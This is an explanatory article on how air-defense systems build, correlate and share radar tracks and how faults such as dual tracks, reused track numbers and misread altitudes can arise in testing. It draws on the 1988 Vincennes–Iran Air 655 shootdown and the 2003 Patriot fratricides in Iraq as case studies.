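# Track Correlation, Data-Link and Altitude Errors in Testing Air-Defense Automation

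## How air-defense systems build and share tracks

Air defense means finding aircraft and missiles, determining whose they are, and stopping the hostile ones before they reach what the defenders are protecting. Radars supply most of the raw information, but crews and computers usually act on tracks rather than on the radar echoes themselves. A track is a system's estimate of one object's position, speed, altitude and identity, which software updates whenever a sensor reports. Each aircraft symbol on a warship's or missile battery's console represents a track, and the programs that rank threats or recommend a shot use tracks as input.

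A track is an estimate, and it can be wrong even when every sensor works as designed. For example, two radars may have slightly different north alignments, or a radio link may drop out for half a minute. Testers compare tracks with ground truth, the actual positions and identities of all objects, which is known exactly only in a simulation or on an instrumented range. Following a single airliner from its first radar echo to the console shows where tracks and ground truth can diverge.

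### From echo to local track

An airliner enters a warship's radar coverage at 100 nautical miles. The radar records each return stronger than a threshold, and the computer converts it into a range and bearing. Rain, waves and birds also produce returns, so the software does not open a track on just one. *Track Generation and Management Within ACES* (Bates, Gassler et al., 2002) describes the usual solution as implemented in ACES, an air- and missile-defense simulation from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The software opens a track once the radar has detected something in at least M of N attempts. Under a three-in-five rule, a radar with an 80% chance of detecting the airliner on each attempt has a 94% chance of opening a track within five attempts. A stricter rule creates fewer false tracks but takes longer to open real ones.

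The software must then assign each later return to the right track. Dietrich (2001), in *Performance Metrics for Correlation and Tracking Algorithms*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes the basic procedure. The software predicts each track's current position and draws a region around it, called the gate, whose size depends on the combined uncertainty of the track and the new measurement. Only measurements inside the gate may update the track. This is often enough to match measurements to tracks, but one measurement can fall inside two gates, two measurements can fall inside one, and a gate can stay empty. The software then needs further rules to choose among candidates, open new tracks and drop old ones.

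Even a single radar that is working properly can have trouble keeping one track per aircraft in a close formation. In Dietrich's example, a fighter banks 90 degrees to join another and flies 50 meters from it. The radar may then produce an extra track, a single track for both aircraft, or tracks that switch back and forth between them. The turn itself may also break the joining fighter's track.

The ship also interrogates the airliner's transponder, a radio that answers with a code and, in one mode, with the aircraft's pressure altitude (Mode C altitude). An operator or an automatic rule uses such evidence to mark the track as friend, hostile, neutral or unknown. This label is linked to the aircraft only through the track. Masinsin (2000) points out in *The Single Integrated Air Picture*, a US Marine Corps War College paper, that when a combat system drops a track, it also loses the track's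 identity, altitude and raid size. When the aircraft reappears a few seconds later, the crew has to identify it again from scratch.

### The correlation test

A second ship sees the same airliner and reports it by radio. The first ship's computer now has its own local track and a remote one, and it must decide whether they describe the same object. Engineers call this decision correlation. In the version that Bates and colleagues describe, the software first moves both tracks to a common time. The step matters more than it may seem: at 480 knots an airliner covers 1.6 nautical miles in 12 seconds. The software then computes a scaled squared distance,

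D² = (x₁ − x₂)′ (P₁ + P₂)⁻¹ (x₁ − x₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are the two estimated positions and P₁ and P₂ are the covariance matrices that express how uncertain each estimate is. If the errors are independent and equal on each horizontal axis, this reduces to

D² = d² / (σ₁² + σ₂²),

with d the separation between the tracks and σ₁ and σ₂ their standard errors per axis. A separation of one mile means little between two vague tracks and a great deal between two precise ones, and the division takes care of that.

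The cutoff for a match depends on how D² is distributed. If both tracks' errors are random, normally distributed and centered on zero, D² for a matching pair follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each quantity compared. For two horizontal axes, 99% of matching pairs fall below 9.2, so 9.2 serves as a 99% gate. ACES also compares altitude and the three components of velocity, and the resulting six degrees of freedom would put the 99% gate at 16.8. When several remote tracks pass, ACES picks the one with the smallest D².

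A registration error is a constant offset in a sensor's position or orientation that shifts all its reports. If the second ship's radar has its north off by 0.5 degrees, the airliner's track at 100 nautical miles moves sideways by 100 × 0.0087 = 0.87 miles. With an error of 0.3 miles per axis in each track, D² is 0.87² / (0.3² + 0.3²), or about 4.2. This is inside the gate, so the tracks merge as they should. At 1 degree, the shift is 1.75 miles and D² is about 17. The tracks fail the test, and the ship now holds a dual track, meaning two tracks for one airliner.

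The effect of a given fault depends on range. With these errors, the gate corresponds to a separation of about 1.3 miles, which a 1-degree offset produces at 74 miles. A crew could therefore see one symbol for an airliner at 60 miles and two for an identical one at 100. The values of 4.2 and 17 leave out the random errors, which increase or decrease the separation at every comparison. With those included, the half-degree pair fails about 22% of the time and the one-degree pair passes about 11%. How long a dual track lasts depends partly on whether and how often the software retests its pairs.

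Widening the gate would get rid of many dual tracks, but it would also fuse different aircraft that are farther apart. In the example, two aircraft within 1.3 miles of each other can already pass as one. Miller and David wrote in *Battle Group Gridlock Demonstration* (1981) that a naval force may use too many weapons on one target that appears as several, and too few on several targets that appear as one.

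The better remedy is to remove the offset before the test. Navies call this gridlock. One ship serves as the reference, and every other ship compares its tracks of commonly observed aircraft with the reference ship's and computes corrections. Miller and David explain that crews using the shipboard system of the time recomputed these corrections only every 30 to 45 minutes or after a visible error, and that operators could not judge whether the corrections were right. Recordings from two radar sites near Washington also contained bearing errors that varied with bearing, which a single constant correction cannot remove. Miller and David's improved algorithm reduced the disagreement between the two radars to nearly the level of the radars' own noise. Later systems align themselves automatically, though Bates and colleagues still gave every simulated ship a residual offset after alignment.

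### Track numbers and reporting responsibility

Military units exchange tracks mainly over Link 11, an older radio network, and Link 16, its faster successor. Link 16 divides time into 12-second frames of 1,536 slots each, which network planners distribute among the participating units. Under a rule called reporting responsibility, only one unit, normally the one with the best data, reports a given track. If every ship transmitted every track it held, the airliner would appear on the link once for each radar that detected it.

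*Network Models Within ACES* (McDonald, Gassler and Holub, 2002) describes the procedure as modeled from the Link 16 rules. Each reported track carries a track quality, a whole number from 0 to 15 that reflects the estimated errors in position and velocity. A unit starts reporting a local track if no one else is reporting it. If its local track correlates with a reported one, the unit compares their qualities, and for aircraft it takes over reporting only if its own value is at least 2 higher. If the values are equal, the unit with the higher unit number reports the track. A unit with local data may also take over if it has received no report on the track for a set period.

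The two-point margin is wider than it looks. McDonald and colleagues approximate the official quality table as

TQ = floor(22.19 − 1.954 log₁₀ B),

with a ceiling of 15. B is the sum over the three axes of the squared position error in feet, plus the squared distance that the velocity error would add in 6 seconds. Horizontal errors of 0.3 nautical miles per axis, as in the worked example, give a quality of 8 if altitude and velocity errors are negligible. Another ship would need a quality of 10, and so errors of about 0.15 miles, before it could take over. The margin keeps responsibility from passing back and forth with every small fluctuation. But the calculation uses each unit's estimate of its own errors. A precise radar with a misaligned north can score well and keep the right to report an aircraft in the wrong place.

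Operators and linked units refer to a track by its track number (TN). The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000), a manual for all four US services, gives the Link 11 range as 0200 to 7777 in octal, which uses only the digits 0 to 7, for a total of 3,968 numbers. Link 16 track numbers have five characters and can include letters, and 00200 to 07777 are treated as the same numbers as those on Link 11. Planners assign each unit a block of numbers. The manual advises a unit that originates tracks on both links to use its Link 11 block on Link 16 as well, to avoid confusion between tracks.

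Our airliner gets its track number from the first unit to report it. When another unit correlates its local track with that report, it adopts the number, and a unit that takes over reporting responsibility keeps it. The scheme works as long as correlation succeeds before a second unit starts reporting. If two ships have already reported the airliner under different numbers, correlating the tracks later, even correctly, means dropping one of the numbers. Anyone still using the dropped number is then referring to no aircraft or, once a unit reissues it, to a different one. The track number of Iran Air Flight 655 changed in this way in 1988 while the crew of USS Vincennes was still assessing the airliner.

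### What reaches the console

A remote track may pass through several translations before an operator sees it. According to the Air Land Sea Application Center, ships with older combat software converted Link 16 messages into Link 11's format for display. The conversion discarded some content and precision, and operators could not tell which link a track had come from. A track's identity can also change, because Link 11 lacks Link 16's "suspect" category. According to Masinsin, a suspect track may arrive as hostile or unknown, or may not appear at all.

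Links also drop out. Masinsin reproduces measurements in which the cruiser USS Horne was connected to the other units on Link 11 for at most 80% of the sampling period, and for less than 15% on the worst frequencies. During a gap, the receiving computer can carry an airliner's track forward along its last known course, so the symbol keeps moving across the screen even if the airliner has turned.

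Software then sorts tracks into categories and ranks them as threats, typically by speed, heading, distance and time to reach a defended asset. ACES, for example, uses a track's elevation, altitude, velocity and range rate to identify it as a ballistic missile, then predicts where the missile will land and draws an ellipse of uncertainty around that point. If the ellipse crosses the boundary of a defended asset, ACES classifies the track as a threat. According to Dietrich, a Patriot battalion's headquarters correlates tracks, resolves conflicts, assesses threats and coordinates engagements, while each of up to six fire units runs its own sequence from search to kill assessment.

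The system then applies engagement rules to the tracks. A simple rule might select any track that is not marked friend, flies faster than a set speed, comes within a set range and is descending. Depending on the crew's chosen mode, the system highlights the matching track, recommends a launch, or fires unless an operator stops it. The software checks these conditions against the track's stored values, so if two aircraft's identities have been swapped, a rule that works as written can still select the wrong aircraft. Lee, Lundy and Krill (2002) recount a prediction from the mid-1970s that automation would make coordination between ships a much larger problem, because the new systems were much faster and could handle much more.

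### The faults, and misreadings of correct data

Testers need to distinguish the several faults that have come up along the airliner's path, because each one calls for a different change to the test data.

| Fault | What it means |
|---|---|
| Dual track | The system holds two tracks for one object. |
| Merged track | The system holds one track for two or more objects. |
| Track swap | Two objects exchange track numbers or identities, often when their paths cross. |
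| Reused number | A number that recently stood for one object now stands for another. |
| False track | The system holds a track where there is no object, for instance because of clutter. |
| Broken track | A track ends while the aircraft flies on, and its identity may end with it. |
| Stale track | The system keeps displaying a track after fresh reports have stopped. |
| Registration error | A constant offset in a sensor's position or orientation shifts all its reports. |
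| Wrong altitude | The track carries an altitude that is not the aircraft's. |

One fault often produces another. For example, a registration error causes a dual track, and the track number changes when the two tracks merge. How often these faults occur in service is hard to establish from open sources. Masinsin had access to the results of ASCIET 99, a US evaluation of how well the services' air defenses worked together to identify aircraft, but the numbers were classified and he could give only his own grades. On a scale of green, yellow and red, he graded both clarity (freedom from dual tracks) and continuity of identification red. Observers at the exercise noted many redundant tracks, and found that friendly tracks tended to become attached to hostile groups after swaps and wrong correlations. Masinsin's grades support the view that these faults were routine in a large exercise, but they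 don't measure how often the faults occurred.

An operator who calls out a descent while the console correctly shows an altitude rising from 10,000 to 12,000 feet has misread the display, which is a different kind of error from a data fault. Testers can tell which kind of error occurred if they have the recorded tracks and can compare them with ground truth. They can reproduce a data fault by changing what the system receives, but to study misreadings they have to put people in front of the display, under time pressure, with correct data.

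A change of track number can cause errors even when the system has followed its rules and the new number is valid. An operator who types in the old number gets a wrong answer to a reasonable query. The same error can occur in software that has stored the old number in an order or a list of targets.

### Why perfect positions exercise none of this

A scenario generator is software that creates the simulated aircraft and events for a test, and it holds the ground truth for all of them. The simplest design passes the true positions straight to the system under test, so none of the errors described above can occur. Each ship receives the same point for the airliner, so D² is zero and correlation cannot fail. No second unit reports the airliner under another number. No clutter opens a false track, the link has no gaps, and each identity stays with the aircraft it was assigned to in the scenario.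 The system may pass every trial, but the trials have tested its engagement rules on input it would not receive in operation. McDonald and colleagues criticized earlier studies of how ships coordinate their fire for assuming exactly one track per object, and called the resulting environment "unrealistic".

Adding random noise to the positions is only a small improvement on its own, because a 99% gate is designed to absorb such noise and rejects only one matching pair in a hundred. In the worked example, a 1-degree offset raises that to about 89 in a hundred. ACES therefore uses two kinds of error, as Bates and colleagues explain. It draws a new random error for every measurement, and at the start of each run it draws a position and an orientation offset for each sensor, which stay fixed until the run ends.

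Even so, the 2002 version of ACES simulated links with perfect connectivity, so no track went stale through a lost link, and it treated every track as a hostile ballistic missile, so no friendly track could inherit an enemy's identity. To introduce these errors, a tester has to use fault injection, which means deliberately adding a specified error to the data that the system under test receives.

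## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes fired two missiles at an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300, had just left Bandar Abbas on a scheduled flight to Dubai and was climbing. Key members of the cruiser's crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending toward them. In the seven minutes before the missiles hit, the airliner's track number changed and its old number went to another aircraft. An operator also attributed to the airliner a transponder reply that probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The misattributed reply clearly influenced the crew, but the role of the reused track number is still disputed.

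The Vincennes carried Aegis, which combines a long-range radar with computers that track and display many aircraft at once. The computers recorded their data on tape, which analysts at a Navy laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, used to reconstruct the airliner's track second by second, along with most console operators' button presses. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry and reported his findings in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

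The analysts could not recover what the captain, his air-warfare adviser and the tactical action officer did at their consoles. The list of radio circuits that the ship's voice recorder covered does not include the internal circuits on which the crew passed the false altitudes, so Fogarty's team had only testimony for those reports.

### From takeoff to intercept

When the airliner took off, the Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery were exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. A second frigate, USS Sides, was about 18 miles from the Vincennes. All times here are Greenwich Mean Time, three and a half hours behind local time in Iran.

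At 06:47 the cruiser's radar detected the airliner 47 miles away at 900 feet, over the runway at Bandar Abbas. An operator marked the track "unknown, assumed enemy" because standing orders applied that label to every track originating in Iran. The Vincennes reported the track on Link 11 as 4474, and seven operators called it up under that number. The airliner's transponder was replying with the civilian code 6760, and the tapes contain no other code received from it.

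A minute later the airliner was at 44 miles and 2,500 feet. USS Sides was also tracking it and reported it on the link as 4131. The computer on the Vincennes correlated the two tracks, kept reporting responsibility, adopted the number 4131, and transmitted a message to drop 4474. This followed the link's rules, and Fogarty's team judged it correct. But the crew knew the airliner as 4474 and now had to call it 4131. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who later wrongly reported that the airliner was descending, remembered that the number had changed while it was still more than 30 miles away.

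At 06:49, the minute the Vincennes made its first radio challenge, the cruiser's Link 11 connection dropped for 28 seconds. The airliner flew about 2.4 miles in that time, but the ship's own radar kept tracking it. The gap mattered more for units that depended on the link, such as the Elmer Montgomery, which never gained radar contact with the airliner, and a radar plane from the carrier Forrestal, which never had its own data on it. The track number changed before the dropout, and nothing in the timeline suggests that the dropout caused any of the later confusion.

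At 06:50, when the airliner was 34 miles away at 6,160 feet, the identification supervisor announced a military transponder code and a possible F-14. Another operator attached the label "F-14" to the airliner's symbol on the large screens at the front of the room. The captain's air-warfare adviser then told the regional commander, aboard a ship at Bahrain, that an Iranian F-14 was inbound.

In the next minute, the crews had two chances to correct the picture, and a new source of error appeared. An officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers III, raised a hand to acknowledge him. Aboard the Sides, a sailor read a code in the 6700 block and judged the aircraft to be a regular airline flight. A shipmate remembered that they had told their tactical action officer, who did not recall hearing it. Meanwhile, HMS Manchester,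 a British warship about 150 miles away, joined Link 11 and transmitted a track numbered 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, 100 to 120 miles southeast of the Vincennes.

At 06:52 the Manchester left the data link. An operator on the Vincennes, at the position labeled FC-1 in the timeline, called up track 4474 for five seconds. His console would have displayed an aircraft 110 miles away on a bearing of 139 degrees, flying at 448 knots. Forty seconds later, track 4474 disappeared from the cruiser's system. The airliner came within 20 miles, the range at which Rogers had said he would fire, but he decided to wait.

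At 16 miles the airliner was at 11,230 feet and climbing. Rogers then began to hear reports that it was descending. He turned the firing key at 06:54:05, and the first missile launched 17 seconds later. It hit the airliner at 06:54:43, eight miles from the ship at 13,500 feet.

### A military reply credited to the airliner

Military and civilian transponders both reply in Mode III, while Mode II is for military aircraft. Airbus told investigators that it had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment. But at about 06:50 the identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply, code 1100, while examining the airliner. American intelligence had associated that code with Iranian F-14s.

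The crew could see transponder replies in two places. The main command system stored each reply with its correlated track, and operators could read the reply along with the track's speed and altitude. A separate device, the remote control indicator, displayed replies from a range window that an operator had set, whether or not they belonged to any track. The window did not move with the selected track. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. During that time the airliner flew several miles toward the ship, while the window stayed over the airfield.

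Weather probably contributed to the misidentification. A duct, a layer of air that traps radio waves near the surface, extended to about 485 feet that morning and greatly increased the range at which the ship could detect signals. Fogarty's team concluded that a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have answered the ship's interrogation, and that the supervisor then attributed its reply to the airliner. They could not identify the aircraft. They also noted that an Iranian C-130 transport was answering in Mode I with code 11, which an operator might confuse with Mode II and code 1100. But the ship's radar detected the C-130 only as the missiles were leaving, so a misreading after its takeoff cannot explain a report four minutes earlier.

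In effect, the supervisor correlated by eye and got it wrong. The software had correlated correctly, and its record for the airliner contained only 6760. After the Mode II report, the tactical information coordinator challenged the track again and received only a Mode III reply, but he kept calling it an F-14. Two other men later remembered seeing the 1100 code, one of them in the main system's readout, although the tapes show it never appeared there.

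Senior reviewers disagreed about how much this mistake mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it not critical. Without it, he wrote, the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and an attacker could reply with a civilian code or not at all. Iranian F-4s that threatened American ships that April had sent no replies all day. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the men handling air defense were convinced from the moment of the F-14 report. The two views are compatible. The rules of engagement may have treated an F-14 and an unknown aircraft alike, but people who believed they were watching an F-14 had less reason to recheck its altitude.

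### Recorded and remembered altitudes

The crew's memories match the tapes fairly well until the airliner is close to the ship, where the two differ. The table lists the altitude in the ship's system at each range, next to what crew members later told investigators.

| Distance from ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitudes that crew members remembered |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 miles | 7,000 ft | 9,000 ft; 8,000 ft and descending |
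| 25 miles | 8,400 ft | 12,000 ft, then descending |
| 22 miles | 9,200 ft | 10,300 ft |
| 15 miles | About 11,000 ft | 11,000 ft; 7,700 ft |
| 10 miles (launch) | 12,950 ft | 10,000 ft and descending; 7,800 ft; 7,000 to 8,000 ft |
| 8 miles (hit) | 13,500 ft | 7,800 ft; 7,000 ft |

Several sources support the recorded climb. The altitudes from the radar and the airliner's own transponder both rose throughout, though they differed by a few hundred feet near the end. Crew members on the Sides remembered a climb to around 11,000 feet. The altitudes the Vincennes sent over Link 11 went from 8,500 feet at 06:51 to 13,500 feet at the moment of the hit.

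The crew's radio challenges are even better evidence, because the ship recorded them as they happened. They gave the airliner's altitude as 4,000 feet at 06:49, 7,000 feet at 06:51, and 9,000 and then 10,000 feet at 06:52. So the men making the challenges were correctly reading a climb off their consoles until the airliner was 20 miles away. One of them, who used the military distress frequency, later testified that the aircraft had reached 12,000 feet at 25 miles and then begun to descend, but the challenge recorded on his frequency that minute gave 9,000 feet.

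After the shootdown, the ship reported an aircraft descending through 7,800 feet, with a speed of 445 knots and the 1100 code. The reported position, nine miles away on a bearing of 5 degrees, fits the airliner just before the hit, but the altitude, speed and code do not. Until the missiles struck, the system had tracked the airliner at no more than 385 knots, and the airliner had climbed through 7,800 feet about three minutes before the hit.

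### Range, falling wreckage and stress

Fogarty's team offered more than one explanation for the mistaken belief that the aircraft was descending. The explanations are easier to judge if one separates the reports Rogers heard before firing from the numbers people remembered afterward.

The investigators thought it "entirely possible" that the tactical information coordinator had confused range with altitude in his reports before firing. He may have called out only ranges, which his listeners took for altitudes, or he may have read the wrong line of his display. When the airliner was 12 miles away, its altitude was 12,370 feet, so "twelve" could have described either. Over the next half minute the range fell from 12 to 9 miles while the altitude rose to about 13,000 feet. The coordinator remembered the airliner at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. Crist describes the reports as a descent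 of 1,000 feet per mile, exactly the rate a listener would infer by mistaking miles for thousands of feet. No recording of the internal circuit exists to confirm this explanation, but it fits the pattern of the false reports better than the others do.

Misreading range as altitude does not explain the figure of 7,800 feet, which is too precise to be a range in whole miles. The investigators concluded that one air controller, who remembered 7,800 feet at six miles, was recalling a real reading of the falling wreckage from 33 seconds after the missile hit. This is consistent with the tapes, which show the aircraft at 8,300 feet at 06:55:14 and 6,500 feet ten seconds later. Interpolation gives 7,800 feet about 34 seconds after the hit. Others may have picked up the figure from him or from their own screens, which would explain why it appears so often in the testimony. But a reading from after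 the hit cannot have influenced the decision to fire.

A third explanation addresses why nobody caught the error. The Navy sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist to Bahrain, and they proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The coordinator was certain that he was tracking an F-14 that was ignoring warnings. He thought the officer in charge of the air-warfare consoles was weak and inexperienced, so he took the lead himself and used every pause on the circuit to update the command team. Toward the end he was yelling. This explanation fits what is known of his behavior, but it would fit almost any mistake he might have made, and the specialists arrived only after the formal hearing had closed. It also explains why the false reports persisted better than it explains how they began.

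The timing of the descent reports also limits how much they could have influenced Rogers's decision. The coordinator testified that he had announced a descent at 11 and nine miles, and possibly at 10. By the recorded ranges, the airliner reached 11 miles within a few seconds of Rogers turning the key. Crowe placed the first report between 15 and 12 miles, an estimated 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, and doubted that it had been decisive. Crist, however, thought that the adviser's last report, of an aircraft descending rapidly toward the ship, "may have been pivotal".

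### The reused number

Rogers has a different explanation, which centers on the track numbers. In the version usually told, he asked what 4474 was doing, using the airliner's original track number, and an operator who typed it in saw the other aircraft. If that aircraft was descending, the operator's answer was accurate but described the wrong track.

Fogarty's published opinions do not rule out this possibility, although at first they seem to. The team found no "dual designations" of 4131 on Link 11 and concluded that no track crossover problem had occurred. By dual designation they meant two aircraft under one number, the reverse of a dual track. The finding is correct for 4131, which referred only to the airliner. However, 4474 referred to two aircraft within a few minutes, and the opinion does not mention that number.

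The record also contains some evidence for the theory. Crew members remembered a speed of 445 or 450 knots, which matches the second aircraft's 448 knots and is at least 60 knots faster than the airliner ever flew before the hit. None of Fogarty's opinions explains that speed. The operator who remembered 12,000 feet at 25 miles was wrong about the airliner by 3,600 feet, but the second aircraft was at 11,900 feet at about that time. Several men placed the start of the descent between 25 and 20 miles, when 4474 was still assigned to the second aircraft. The analysts could not recover activity at the consoles of Rogers, his adviser and the tactical action officer, so someone there could have called up 4474 without it showing in the recovered data.

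Other parts of the record count against this explanation. The tapes cover the tactical information coordinator's console, and the timeline shows nobody calling up 4474 after the Manchester reused it, apart from the five-second look at position FC-1. The coordinator, who was the main source of the false altitudes, remembered the change of number. Crist found that Rogers had kept his own console on the gunboats and was relying on spoken reports. The biggest problem is that the second aircraft's track left the system too soon. Even if the five-second look came at the end of 06:52, the track was gone by about 06:53:45, which is when, by Fogarty's estimate, the altitude reports to Rogers stopped being correct. The timeline lists the look before a challenge that the ship made at 20 miles, so the track probably left earlier still. Typing in 4474 during the last 20 seconds before the key turned should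 have brought up no aircraft.

The record also does not establish that the second aircraft was descending, because it contains only one altitude for 4474 over the Gulf of Oman. To get from 11,900 to 7,800 feet in the 40 seconds before the track vanished, the aircraft would have had to descend at more than 6,000 feet per minute. A strike aircraft could do that, but nothing in the timeline supports it. If the events in that entry are in order, the Manchester had also left the link by then, so the operator may have seen a stale track whose altitude was no longer changing.

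It matters to testers which unit gave the number 4474 to the second aircraft. In Fogarty's timeline it was the Manchester, which transmitted the number about three minutes after the Vincennes had dropped it. The Manchester was not on the link when the Vincennes sent its drop message. Separate number blocks should have prevented the reuse, and Fogarty's team did not explain why they failed. The blocks may have overlapped, or the Manchester may have been passing on a number from a third unit.

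The redacted report released by the US Department of Defense leaves blank the entries on the Sides's use of 4131 and the Manchester's use of 4474. It keeps the five-second look at 4474, including the altitude of 11,900 feet. Its readers can see that the airliner's first track number had moved to an aircraft 110 miles away, but not how, and might reasonably suppose that the Aegis computer had reissued it.

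Dotterway's (1992) master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, is the most detailed defense of Rogers's view. She used the unclassified version of Fogarty's report, transcripts of a Senate hearing, and her own interviews with Rogers. To find out why the crew's memories disagreed with the tapes, she plotted remembered against recorded altitude, range and speed and ran regressions. She concluded that the results supported Rogers on both the track number and the presence of another aircraft. In her view, the most important cause was the crew's failure to tell two aircraft apart, and stress mattered less than Fogarty had thought. She attributed that failure to a lack of negative feedback, meaning corrections that pull a system back from error.

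Her method can show that remembered values don't follow the airliner's recorded path and may cluster as if they came from another source. It is less able to show that this source was a particular aircraft, because the men whose memories she used had talked to each other and watched the wreckage fall, and either could create a pattern that looks like a second track. Rogers, whose account she was testing, was also one of her sources and had an obvious interest in the result. A 2018 Navy history also gives weight to the reused track number. But claims that the second aircraft was descending, or that the cruiser's computer reassigned 4474, need evidence beyond Fogarty's timeline.

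Judging by that timeline, the reuse of the track number was a real fault, but its effect is unproven. The confusion of range with altitude explains more of what Rogers heard in the last half minute. But the remembered speed is hard to dismiss as coincidence. Both errors may have occurred, and an early glance at track 4474 may have helped persuade someone that the aircraft was fast and no longer climbing.

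Dotterway's point about feedback holds whichever explanation is right. Rogers's air-warfare adviser had a readout of the track's altitude on the console in front of him. According to Crist, a quick look would have shown that the altitude was increasing, but the adviser did not look. The adviser testified that he had no reason to doubt men he had worked with and found reliable.

### What the system's data would have told the captain

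In the US Department of Defense report, Fogarty gave his opinion that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had used its data as his only source of tactical information.

Relying on the system's data might not have prevented the shootdown. Fogarty listed 16 grounds for the decision to fire and found that the data contradicted two of them, the military transponder code and the descent. Most of the others would have remained even if the crew had read the data correctly. The aircraft had taken off from a field that the Iranian military also used, it was heading for the ship, and it had not answered any warning. Rogers also knew of intelligence that predicted an attack around the July 4 holiday. The system did label the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy", but only because orders required an operator to enter that label. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever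 advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type.

No track triggered the ship's automatic alerts during the engagement. The only automatic identification rule described in the unredacted findings would have marked a track as an assumed enemy if it was flying between 1,150 and 2,200 knots at 55,000 feet or higher. However, the airliner could have met every condition of the simple engagement rule in the previous section except the descent. Without that condition, the software would have chosen the same target as the crew, even with correct data.

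The first consequence for testers is that a test of the Aegis system alone would have found very little wrong, because it detected the airliner promptly, correlated two ships' reports, kept one track throughout and recorded a steady climb. A test of the crew alone, with clean data and one fixed track number per aircraft, would have missed the causes of confusion. The failures were in how the crew and the system worked together. The range window on one device did not follow the track the operator selected on another, and Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for a way to link them. The crew also passed altitudes by voice, although several consoles displayed the correct values.

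The regional commander approved the engagement after a spoken report that the aircraft was an F-14. His flagship's Link 11 equipment was not working, so he could not see the track the Vincennes was transmitting, which showed the aircraft climbing.

The cruiser's training before the deployment had tested some of this, but under easier conditions. In a May 9 exercise off the Philippines, 17 aircraft made simulated attacks, and the crew had to pick them out from other military and civilian traffic. They relied mainly on Mode IV, a coded military signal that identifies friendly aircraft but cannot distinguish an enemy fighter from an airliner, since neither answers it. The Navy had sent the Vincennes early, so the crew also missed two exercises that ships normally completed before going to the Gulf.

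Fogarty recommended making live missile exercises more demanding by having some of the incoming drones fly airline routes with airline transponder codes, close to simulated hostile targets. Pilots who normally played attackers could play airliners instead. Crist wanted battle simulations to measure human performance, so that the Navy could see how overload and stress affect people. Both proposals would test people, displays and ambiguous traffic together. Neither would reproduce the track number's change from 4474 to 4131 or the later reuse of 4474, so testers would have to introduce those events deliberately.

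A combined test also has to record more than the Vincennes did. Besides ground truth and the recorded tracks, testers need every call-up at every console and everything said on the internal circuits, all timed by one clock. With such a recording from July 3, investigators could have determined whether the coordinator said "eleven miles" or "eleven thousand feet", and whether anyone called up track 4474.

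## Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Unlike the Vincennes crew, who misjudged a correct computer track, US Army Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 trusted computers that had classified allied aircraft as incoming missiles. On March 22 a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado, ZG710, and killed both men aboard. On April 2 Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In another incident, the pilot of a US F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, but no one was hurt.

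A Patriot battery is one of the fire units under a battalion headquarters and consists of a radar, a control station for the crew, and several launchers. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee whose task force reviewed Patriot's performance for the Pentagon, reported that the batteries in Iraq were assigned to stop short-range ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft. They could also fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and in the F/A-18 case it reported a ballistic missile.

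### A Tornado that met the criteria for a missile

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait at 02:48 local time. It had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet when the missile struck. The RAF's Board of Inquiry published its findings in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The battery misidentified the aircraft, but nothing in the findings suggests that it had the wrong position.

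Patriot's software recognizes hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a transponder reply. Its programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so the criteria were very broad. The Tornado met them as it started down toward the base. The Board thought that the criteria should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the Board judged that if they had delayed, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

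The battery interrogated the track and received no answer. Its equipment for Mode IV, the encrypted military mode, was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode I, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's ground crew had tested its Mode IV transponder before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault. Yet the Board found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered anyone during the mission. It concluded that the most likely explanation was a power failure that gave the crew no warning. If so, the Mode I codes might not have helped, since a transponder without power cannot answer in any mode. The Board still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

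The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighboring battery. They never saw the tracks that other units held. The Board thought a wider air picture would probably have helped them recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. It also suspected that poor communications had made it harder for the battery to get the Mode I codes. If so, the same communications problem removed two separate checks on the aircraft's identity.

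It is less clear how much of the firing was automatic. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only when an operator authorizes it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew "launched the missile" but does not give the mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces both shootdowns to the Army's decision to rely on automatic mode.

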